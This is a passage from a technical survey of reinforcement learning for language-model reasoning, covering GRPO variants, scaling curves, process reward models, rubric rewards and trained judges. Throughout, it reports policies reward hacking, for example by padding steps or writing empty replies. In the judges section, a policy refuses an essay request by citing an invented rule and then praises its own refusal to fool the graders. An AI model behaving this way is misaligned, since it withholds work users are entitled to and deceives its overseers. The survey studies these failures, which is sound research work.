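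Stage 4 lasted 1,700 steps. An answer checker scored the reasoning tasks throughout, while learned reward models for helpfulness and safety were used only in the last 400 steps. Guo and colleagues had found that longer training on preference rewards led to reward hacking. In the run they show, the score from the helpfulness model kept rising while the policy got worse at Codeforces problems. DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, supplied the preferences by comparing 66,000 pairs of responses.

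R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and did worse on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, at 78.8% compared with 88.1%. So the extra stages gained little in mathematics over plain reinforcement learning. They did make the model's output readable and the model useful for other tasks, and they raised its Codeforces programming rating from 1,444 to 2,029.

### Faults in GRPO and their corrections

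Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Bay and Yearick work out exactly how much. If $k$ of $G$ responses are right, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

and GRPO's update for the question is $\sigma$ times the difference between the average gradient of the right responses and that of the wrong ones. Without the division, the factor would be $\sigma^2$. In a group of eight with one right answer, $\sigma$ is 0.33 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.11, compared with 0.5 and 0.25 for an even split. The harder question therefore gets 66% of the weight of the evenly split one with the division, and 44% without it.

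Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", skips dividing by the group's standard deviation, so that training raises average accuracy without favoring the easiest and hardest prompts. The extra weight on those prompts may not do any harm. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled. Khatri and colleagues trained real models using the group's standard deviation, the whole batch's, or no division at all, and all three methods performed about equally well.

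GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses. A wrong response with an advantage of −0.58 therefore gets a penalty of −0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only −0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long. This weakens the pressure on the policy to keep wrong answers short. Dr. GRPO corrects this as well. The bias may not explain why R1-Zero's traces grew longer, because the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length.

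Groups that provide no learning signal add nothing to the update but still count in the average, so if they make up 44% of a batch, the update shrinks to 56% of its proper size and is based on fewer questions. DAPO, another variant from 2025, discards these groups and samples more questions until the batch is full. Khatri and colleagues dropped them without replacing them, which takes less compute, and reached higher accuracy than when they kept them.

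DAPO's other main change is to set a higher clipping limit for increases in a token's probability than for decreases. With $\epsilon$ = 0.2, a token with a probability of 50% can reach 60% in one round, while a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%. Unusual choices that turn out well therefore become common only slowly, and the policy may settle into a few habits before it has tried much else. DeepSeek had used a much looser limit, $\epsilon$ = 10, in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, after finding that tight clipping removed the gradient of too many tokens. CISPO, from the developers of MiniMax-M1, caps the weight of a token whose ratio is too high but still lets the token contribute to the update.

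Another mismatch is that the reward is given for the whole response, while the ratio $\rho$ corrects each token separately for changes in the policy. GSPO uses a single ratio for the whole response, to match the reward. When Khatri and colleagues compared loss functions on an 8-billion-parameter model, GSPO and CISPO both reached substantially higher accuracy than DAPO, with CISPO slightly ahead of GSPO late in training.

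One fault comes from the hardware and software rather than the formula. Large training runs generate responses with one program and compute updates with another. Rounding makes the two programs' token probabilities differ slightly even when the parameters are identical, so the ratios are wrong from the start. Khatri and colleagues found that using 32-bit precision in the final layer of both programs raised their projected accuracy for very long training from 52% to 61%, a larger gain than most changes of algorithm gave.

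Many large-scale runs now leave out the KL penalty. This is less risky than in RLHF because an answer checker applies the same rules however far the policy has moved from its starting point.

### How gains scale with compute

Comparing these methods in short runs can be misleading, since one that learns quickly may also level off early. Khatri and colleagues, working mainly at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure the whole curve. They trained on about 52,000 math problems, tested on 1,000 others from the same collection, and found that accuracy after an amount of compute $C$ followed

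$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Accuracy starts at $R_0$ and approaches a ceiling $A$. It has made half of its total gain when $C$ equals $C_{\text{mid}}$, and a larger $B$ makes the climb steeper. Suppose accuracy starts at 30%, the ceiling is 60%, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 4,000 GPU-hours and $B$ is 2. The model reaches 45% after 4,000 GPU-hours, 54% after 8,000 and 58% after 16,000. The last doubling uses as much compute as all the earlier training and adds four points.

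Khatri and colleagues combined the best existing techniques, including CISPO and the precision fix, in a recipe called ScaleRL. They used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half well.

Some choices raised the accuracy that training could eventually reach, while others mainly made training faster. Allowing responses of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised final accuracy. Larger batches also raised final accuracy. Model size had a bigger effect. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute.

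The effects of the algorithm are harder to separate. When the team added either CISPO or the precision fix to a basic recipe, accuracy levelled off at a higher value. When the team removed either one from ScaleRL, the 8-billion-parameter model reached nearly the same final accuracy and mostly learned more slowly. Some techniques apparently compensate for the absence of others, so a gain measured on plain GRPO may disappear in a better recipe.

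Bay and Yearick calculate that a question the policy solves 5% of the time needs a group of 69 responses for its expected update to reach 95% of the strength it would have in a very large group, while one it solves half the time needs only 11. Yet Khatri and colleagues found almost no difference between groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32 when they kept the total number of responses fixed. With a fixed total, larger groups mean fewer questions per batch, which may cancel the benefit.

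All these curves describe new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether prediction also works on other tasks. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO for 200 steps, fitted curves to its scores, and continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Besides the S-shaped curve, they fitted a simpler one,

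$$R(C) = R_0 + B \log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. This can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but over the first 200 steps the two curves were often almost indistinguishable.

After that they diverged. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight-line prediction, while one trained on mathematics and code leveled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less reliable for programming and planning. A short run can therefore fit a curve very well and still reveal little about where performance will level off. The mathematical reason Cheng and colleagues offer is that both formulas closely approximate the same learning process over a limited range.

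Commercial laboratories have published less detail about their scaling. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Cheng and colleagues note that in April 2026 Meta reported training scores for its Muse Spark model that rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps. But scores on training problems can keep rising after progress on new problems has slowed. A tenfold increase in compute could bring a large gain or almost none, depending on how close the model already was to its ceiling.

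## Step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

An answer checker gives GRPO at most one bit of information about a response of thousands of tokens. If one bad step ruins a solution with nineteen good ones, the update makes all twenty less likely. Step scores from a PRM should help with this credit assignment problem and make learning faster, but the policy then learns to write steps that the PRM scores highly, whether or not they are correct.

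### Adding up the scores

Shao and colleagues built step scores into GRPO in the same paper that introduced the algorithm. A PRM scores every step of every response in the group. The algorithm subtracts the average of all these scores and divides by their standard deviation. If $\tilde r_{i,j}$ is the normalized score of step $j$ in response $i$, which has $K_i$ steps, every token in step $k$ gets the advantage

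$$\hat{A}_{i,k} = \sum_{j=k}^{K_i} \tilde r_{i,j}$$

A step therefore gets credit or blame for itself and every step after it. Suppose a response has three steps with normalized scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −1. The third step has an advantage of −1, the second 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the first 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. The update makes the third step much less likely and the second somewhat less likely, and leaves the probability of the first unchanged.

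But the sum also grows with the number of well-scored steps. Suppose the model begins the same solution with two extra steps that score +0.5 each, such as restating the question and announcing a plan. The five advantages are then +1, +0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, so the update makes the padding more likely even though the solution still contains the same mistake. Normalization gives some protection, because padding scores close to average once every response in the group contains it, but by then the policy has already learned to pad. When steps score below average, the sum instead penalizes longer solutions.

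On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the step-reward version did better than outcome-only GRPO on both GSM8K and MATH. Shao and colleagues plot these results but give no exact figures. Both versions used learned reward models, so the experiment did not compare step scores with an answer checker. In a separate experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, they retrained the reward model on the policy's latest responses, mixed with 10% older data, because the old reward model might no longer score the new policy's responses accurately. This improved results, mostly in the first round.

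### DeepSeek's case against PRMs

A year later DeepSeek trained R1 without a PRM. *DeepSeek-R1* lists PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons:

1. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be unreliable, and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale.
3. A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more compute and complicates the training.

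The paper gives no figures for these attempts. It says that PRMs are good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, and that the team's failures don't mean the approach can't work. But in large-scale reinforcement learning, the team found the benefit too small to justify the extra computation.

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, in which a value model guides the choice of each next part of a solution and is then trained on the answers found. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, and limiting the number of branches could leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions. It was also hard to train a value model accurate enough to guide each step.

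DeepSeek's two papers are compatible. In the earlier comparison, the policy could exploit the reward model in either version, whereas for R1 the alternative to a PRM was an answer checker. R1-Zero also trained for thousands of steps, on responses of up to 65,536 tokens, compared with a limit of 1,024 in the main DeepSeekMath run. A longer run gives a policy more chances to find a PRM's weak points.

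### Taking the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame much of the hacking on the sum. Their method, PURE, scores a solution by its worst step, as some best-of-N methods do. If $w$ is the worst step and $r_t$ is the PRM's score for step $t$, the return used to compute the advantage is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \leq w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

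For scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −1, all three steps have a return of −1. Adding well-scored steps at the beginning doesn't change this, because the minimum is still −1. Steps after the worst one have a return of 0, since they can't affect the minimum. PURE approximates this rule by weighting each score by $e^{-r_t/T}$, rescaling the weights to add up to 1, and summing as usual. With a small $T$, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score.

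One training response had three planning steps and six solving steps, some of them wrong. Before a baseline was subtracted, the sum-based rule gave the planning steps advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and gave every solving step a negative advantage. A policy trained on such updates learns to plan but never solve the problem. The minimum-based rule instead gave all nine steps negative advantages, with the lowest, −0.32, at the first wrong step.

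Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. With the sum, training of the 7-billion-parameter math model collapsed at step 25. By step 80 its average score on five tests was about 30%, well below the 39.5% it had before training. The minimum gave much better results:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
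| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Answer checker | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| PRM with minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| PRM with minimum, plus checker on a tenth of the problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

The runs that used the PRM reached the checker-only run's accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, the five scores printed for the PRM-only run average 48.3%, the same as for the checker-only run, not the reported 49.3%. The same model's 53.3% average with the combined reward depends heavily on one small contest set, AMC23, where the combined reward scored 82.5% and the checker alone 60.0%. On the other four tests, they averaged 46.0% and 45.3%, respectively. The advantage of combining the rewards is more convincing for Qwen2.5-7B, where it appears on four of the five tests.

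The minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Around training step 270 of the PRM-only run, the PRM's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. The PRM scores each step without access to later steps, so it gave high scores to harmless openings even though no solution followed. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems was enough to stop this.

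A different choice of baseline led to another kind of reward hacking. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step score once for every step, responses with more steps were penalized more, and the policy learned to write the whole response as one step. This is a practical consequence of DeepSeek's first objection. A policy that controls where steps begin and end can manipulate any reward that depends on the number of steps.

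The answer checker also had a weakness. In a run with doubled process rewards, the policy began to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. The checker marked them correct, the PRM did not penalize them, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving repetitive responses a reward of 0 helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detection program missed.

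### Rewarding progress

Another reply to the padding problem changes what a step score measures. Let $V_t$ be the chance of reaching the right answer after step $t$, and $V_0$ the chance before the first step. The progress made by step $t$ is $V_t - V_{t-1}$, which is the step's advantage. A step that lowers the chance from 0.75 to 0.125 has a progress of −0.625, while restating the question leaves the chance about the same and earns about 0. Over a whole solution of $n$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

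$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} (V_t - V_{t-1}) = V_n - V_0$$

Since $V_n$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, padding can't raise the total. But the total depends only on the outcome and the starting chance of success. In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur and colleagues therefore measured progress with a separate model, called the prover, which finishes the solution in place of the policy. A step then earns credit if it raises the prover's chance of a right answer, even if the policy can't yet use it.

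VinePPO replaces PPO's learned value model with estimates from sampled completions, according to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025). It estimates $V_t$, the policy's own chance of success from a given point, by averaging the rewards of several completions sampled from that point, as in a soft rollout label. This gives a more precise update than one result for the whole response, and there is no learned reward to hack. However, like rollout labeling, it takes a lot of compute.

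PRIME avoids the extra completions by using an implicit PRM, which derives a score for every token from a model trained only on outcomes. During reinforcement learning, PRIME keeps training that PRM on the policy's new responses and their checked answers. This at least partly addresses all three of DeepSeek's objections, because the method doesn't need to divide the text into steps, needs no step labels, and updates the PRM along with the policy. It still depends on an answer checker. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9%, compared with 48.3% for their own checker-only run from the same base model. The two models had different training data, so such a small gap is weak evidence about the method.

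Progress and PRIME's scores don't measure whether a step is correct, so they can reward the muddled second step of the face-mask trace, as rollout labels can.

### Step scores only where every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* is more cautious and uses the PRM only when every answer in a group is wrong. GRPO would give all of those answers an advantage of 0, so VeriGate uses step scores instead. Such groups are common. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got no reward on 45.6% of the MATH prompts. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training is ordinary GRPO. If all the answers are right, the PRM stays off, even though the checker can't distinguish between them either.

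For these groups, VeriGate adds up the scores from each step to the end of the response, and then normalizes the totals across the group. If $c_{i,j}$ is the total from step $j$ of response $i$, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\text{std}(c)}$$

where $\bar c$ is the average total. If the policy finds a style that raises all the totals in a group equally, or multiplies them all by the same positive number, the advantages stay the same. This doesn't protect against padding in some of the responses. Suppose the PRM gives every step 0.8, and one wrong response has two steps while another has four. The totals are 1.6 and 0.8 for the short response and 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8 for the long one, and their average is 1.73. Only the first two steps of the longer response are above average, so the update favors them. The gate limits the damage, because the checker takes over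 as soon as one response in the group is right.

*VeriGate* tested the gate and the step scores separately on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Averaged over the six tests it used, accuracy in percent was:

| How training uses the PRM | Without the gate | With the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product of step scores as one reward per response | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| Separate advantages for each step | 21.7 | 27.8 |

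Ordinary GRPO averaged 24.8% and Dr. GRPO 26.6%, so most of the benefit came from letting the checker decide whenever it could. With the gate in place, scoring steps separately added about one point.

The paper's headline improvements are larger, at about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These figures match the average of the relative gains on each test. By that measure, a rise on AMC from 15.1% to 27.7% counts as an 84% gain, and one more correct answer out of 30 on AIME counts as a 50% gain for the larger model. In percentage points, the average score rose by 3.0 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger.

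Another experiment used only prompts on which the smaller model had failed every time. With the product of step scores as the reward, the policy's responses averaged 0.51 on the PRM used in training but only 0.03 on a second PRM, Math-Shepherd. VeriGate's responses averaged 0.20 and 0.14. The gap between 0.51 and 0.03 is good evidence of hacking, since real improvement should have raised both scores. Fewer than 2% of the answers were right in both cases, so VeriGate had not made these problems solvable either. Among wrong responses, the ones with high PRM scores were generally longer, in words and in steps. Adding steps can't increase a product of probabilities, so the PRM itself must have given higher scores to long, orderly text.

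### How much do step rewards add in theory?

Theoretical work suggests that outcome and process supervision are less different than they seem. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that the extra data needed to learn from outcomes alone grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, even though the number of possible solutions grows exponentially. The proof assumes that the outcome is the sum of unseen step rewards and that the data have good coverage, meaning that the steps a good policy would take, in the situations where it would take them, appear often enough in the data.

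That condition is hardest to meet where step labels would be most useful, on problems the policy never solves, because its samples then contain no complete good solution to learn from. A polynomial factor can also be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 30-step problem would need 900 times as much data. The theorem rules out an exponential disadvantage, but step labels could still greatly reduce the amount of data a developer needs.

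Sullivan and Koller argue that GRPO already rewards steps. Take the earlier example of four responses with only the first one right, and advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Suppose the first two responses begin with exactly the same tokens and then diverge. On the shared opening, the update combines +1.73 and −0.58, for an average of +0.58. Now suppose a PRM had scored that opening by the average reward of the responses that contain it, which is 0.5. The group's average reward is 0.25 and its standard deviation 0.433, so the opening's advantage would be (0.5 − 0.25)/0.433, again +0.58. In general, if $\lambda$ is a set of responses with a common opening, $\bar r_\lambda$ their average reward and $\bar r$ the group's, then

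$$\sum_{i \in \lambda} \hat{A}_i = |\lambda| \, \frac{\bar r_\lambda - \bar r}{\text{std}}$$

The hidden PRM scores an opening the same way a soft rollout label does, using the other responses in the group as the completions.

The proof assumes one update per batch, so that no clipping occurs, and equal weight for every token in the group, which the original GRPO does not use. The result also matters only if some responses in a group begin with the same tokens. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, such shared openings were missing from only 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses and from none of 1,100 groups of 36. This criterion is easy to meet, since a few responses need only share a single token that the others lack. But the proportion of tokens in shared openings rose considerably during training, as the policy's responses became more alike.

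Once a response diverges from the others in its group, GRPO gives all its remaining tokens the same advantage, so an error there is treated the same as the correct steps around it. The hidden PRM also estimates how likely a response is to succeed after a given step, not whether the step is correct. The theorem shows that a group of responses contains more information about steps than the formula suggests, but GRPO already uses that information, and a good external PRM could add more.

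Sullivan and Koller also propose λ-GRPO, which divides the update for each shared token by the number of responses that share it. They point out that a successful response may share its opening with several failures. GRPO then lowers the probability of that opening once for every response containing it, which makes the success harder to repeat. However, the repeated updates give common openings the weight they have under the policy, so removing them changes the objective. In three of four comparisons on two small models, λ-GRPO had a higher average score across five tests than GRPO. For the Qwen model with a KL penalty, the average rose from 53.9% to 57.4%. All four λ-GRPO runs also reached a higher peak accuracy on validation problems, in less than half as many steps on average.

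### A direct comparison on GSM8K

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared process and outcome rewards directly. At New York University, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K with GRPO. The outcome reward was the usual check of the final answer. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in GSM8K's written solution, with a penalty if the model wrote more than 1.5 times as many steps as the solution did. They also tried weighted mixtures of the two:

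| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 63.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8 |

The ten-point gap between the pure rewards is large, about 130 of the 1,319 test questions, but each figure comes from a single training run. Accuracy was 4.5 points lower when a tenth of the weight moved from the outcome reward to the step scores. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflict, but random variation between runs could also explain the drop.

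The process reward here comes from a program that compares numbers with a human-written solution, not from a learned PRM. The method therefore needs a full reference solution for every problem, and it gives no credit for valid calculations missing from the reference. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces the answer, so the "process-only" reward also includes some information about the outcome. A very small model that seldom reaches the right answer has the most to gain from partial credit. The experiment is good evidence that such a model learns faster from reference steps, but it doesn't show whether a larger model would benefit from a learned PRM.

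On 45 questions chosen to cover a range of difficulty, the share of logically valid traces fell from 56% before training to 40% for the outcome-only model and 22% for the process-only model. The process-only model's traces also differed most in length from the reference solutions, by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for the outcome-only model. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that process-only training leads to more valid steps and chain lengths closer to the reference.

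After process-only training, even the share of steps that matched the reference, which the process reward was meant to raise, fell from 79% to 64% on these questions. The model sometimes repeated steps or strayed from the right calculation before returning to it, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, often found contradictions in its traces. The mixture that gave the outcome a tenth of the weight had the highest share of valid traces, at 60%. With only 45 questions, the difference between 22% and 40% is eight traces. Still, its direction is the opposite of that in DeepMind's 2022 study, where process supervision reduced trace errors and barely changed the final answers.

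## Rewards when no program can check the answer

An answer checker needs a short result to compare or code to run. A proof provides neither, because the problem already states the conclusion and only the argument can be graded. Essays can be good in many ways, and medical advice can name the right drug but leave out a dangerous side effect. DeepSeek therefore kept proofs out of R1's training and used learned reward models for general requests.

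When no program can check the answer, newer methods combine chain-of-thought, process supervision and reinforcement learning. A language model judges the response and scores it, so the reward comes from a trained model, as in RLHF. The judge often writes a chain of thought before scoring, and it may check each step of the response. Developers can also train the judge by RLVR, using responses for which they already know the right verdict.

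### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging responses to one prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for about 20,000 science questions. Both models worked from reference answers and wrote 7.5 criteria per question on average.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose a response applies the formula correctly, uses all the patient's data and recommends the full 780 mEq. A strict judge would mark it like this:

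| Criterion (shortened) | Category | Weight | Met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies the formula | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then adjusts the dose for safety | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
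| Notes that the base deficit calls for caution | Optional | 0.3 | No |
| Avoids ignoring the risks of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | No |

If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds it met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The response recommends five times the right dose and earns 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. A judge that overlooks the second half of the fourth criterion would give it 0.45. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10, instead of using the sum.

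They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the single rating worked best overall. Its relative gains over a judge without a rubric were up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of that gain may come from fitting this judge's grading, a problem the exam result doesn't have.

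In a smaller experiment, they trained on some of the HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge used | Score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Only the question and response | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8 |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and using both added 12. Much of the benefit of rubrics may therefore come from the expert knowledge in the answers they are based on.

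### How policies exploit rubrics

Over-optimization, which Gao and colleagues measured for RLHF, also occurs with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies against a weak judge and a strong one, then had three stronger models check the judges' decisions. At each checkpoint, they examined the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of these that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In 36% of the wrong decisions, the judge had accepted part of a criterion as the whole, like the careless judge in the bicarbonate example.

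A strong judge can't make up for a rubric that omits criteria. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge during training, the three evaluator models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. They rated the trained policy's answers about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% covered avoiding errors or unwanted content. A policy can raise such a score by adding more text, much as policies in RLHF exploit reward models that favor long answers. The evaluators without rubrics were also language models, and each training run was done only once.

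Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked a policy with 8 billion parameters over 600 training steps. On hard HealthBench questions, the score from the judge used in training rose to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. To keep any single trick from always earning a high score, they ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. This reduced the fall on science questions to 16 to 18 points, so it slowed the reward hacking but did not stop it.

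Other successors change the rubric itself. A criterion that every response in a group meets adds the same amount to every reward, so it doesn't help GRPO tell the responses apart. *RARE* (2026) replaces such criteria during training. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, also updates its rubrics as the policy changes, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests judges by deleting the passage that earned a response credit for a criterion, and finds that some judges still give the credit. Removing this undeserved credit can turn a response's advantage from positive to negative, so the original update would have reinforced a response it should have discouraged.

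### Judges trained to reason

A program can check a judge model's verdict if the developer knows in advance which of two responses is better. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built 22,000 such pairs without human labels. For math problems, the worse response was a solution with a wrong answer. For ordinary requests, it was a model's answer to an altered version of the request. The judge wrote a chain of thought before picking the better response, and it was trained using GRPO with rewards for correct verdicts. Judges often favor a response because of its position in the pair, so one of the rewards was given only if the judge chose correctly in both orders.

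This training raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, from 48.6% to 60.0%. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that was not trained as a judge, scored 68.9%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a judge that first writes its own principles for the request, then critiques the responses and scores each from 1 to 10. The judge earns a reward of 1 if the best response gets the highest score and −1 if it doesn't. To use more compute on a judgment, they sampled several critiques, filtered out poor ones with a second reward model, and added up the scores. In results cited by Whitehouse and colleagues, 32 filtered samples raised the judge's accuracy on a large set of comparisons from 62.2% to 65.2%.

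Accuracy on fixed comparisons is a poor guide to how a judge performs as a reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, showed this with a design like Gao and colleagues'. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some learned to give only the score. Others first imitated the gold judge's reasoning and then trained with GRPO on the reward

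$$1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the gold score and $\hat s$ the judge's own. A judge that is off by three points still earns 0.89.

On fixed examples, a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more closely than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But when judges supplied the training reward, policies trained against non-reasoning judges got nearly perfect scores from those judges and increasingly poor ones from the gold judge. This happened even when a non-reasoning judge was given rubrics written by the gold judge. Policies trained against reasoning judges also got high scores from the gold judge.

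But one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to deceive both judges. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits, it refused, citing an invented rule against writing essays. It then wrote a marker for the end of its response and added a note praising the refusal. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 outputs the team read. In a creative writing test, GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, preferred the policy's outputs to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

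Wen and colleagues found this failure with human evaluators. It also limits what a second judge can reveal. A fall in the stronger judge's score, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, is good evidence of hacking, but a rise doesn't show that the responses have improved.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

For proofs, a judge can at least look for definite mistakes. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one model to grade proofs and another to write them. They used 17,503 contest problems and a general DeepSeek model's attempts at proving them, and worked in four stages:

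1. **Train a grader.** Experts gave a sample of the proofs a score $s$ of 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound apart from minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The grader, which the team calls a verifier, learned to write an analysis followed by a score $s'$. Its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$.
2. **Check the grader.** A grader could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score but inventing the faults. Experts therefore scored the analyses too, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. The grader's reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's score.
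3. **Train the prover.** The prover writes a proof and then grades its own work. If the grader gives the proof $s$, the prover gives it $s'$, and the self-assessment gets a quality score $m$, the reward is
$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$
4. **Label new proofs automatically.** As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find. The team ran many analyses of each new proof and checked every reported fault several times. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no fault held up. Unclear cases went to experts or were dropped. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels entirely.

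A rigorous proof with an accurate self-assessment receives a reward of 1. If the proof is fatally flawed, the prover receives 0 for rating it perfect and up to 0.24 for describing the flaw accurately. The team added self-assessment because the prover had tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the grader easily found faults.

The second check raised the average quality of the grader's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing the accuracy of its scores. However, the meta-verifier both measured this quality and supplied part of the reward, so over-optimization could have inflated the improvement. The team reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but does not give the agreement rate.

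For the hardest competition problems, the prover started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then rewrote the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the final proofs:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

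The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 beat the best human score of 90. Because people graded these proofs, the results are strong evidence that the grader can guide a prover to valid arguments. They don't show how often the prover got flawed proofs past the grader during training, which is the failure one would expect from RLHF.

### Is grading a whole proof process supervision?

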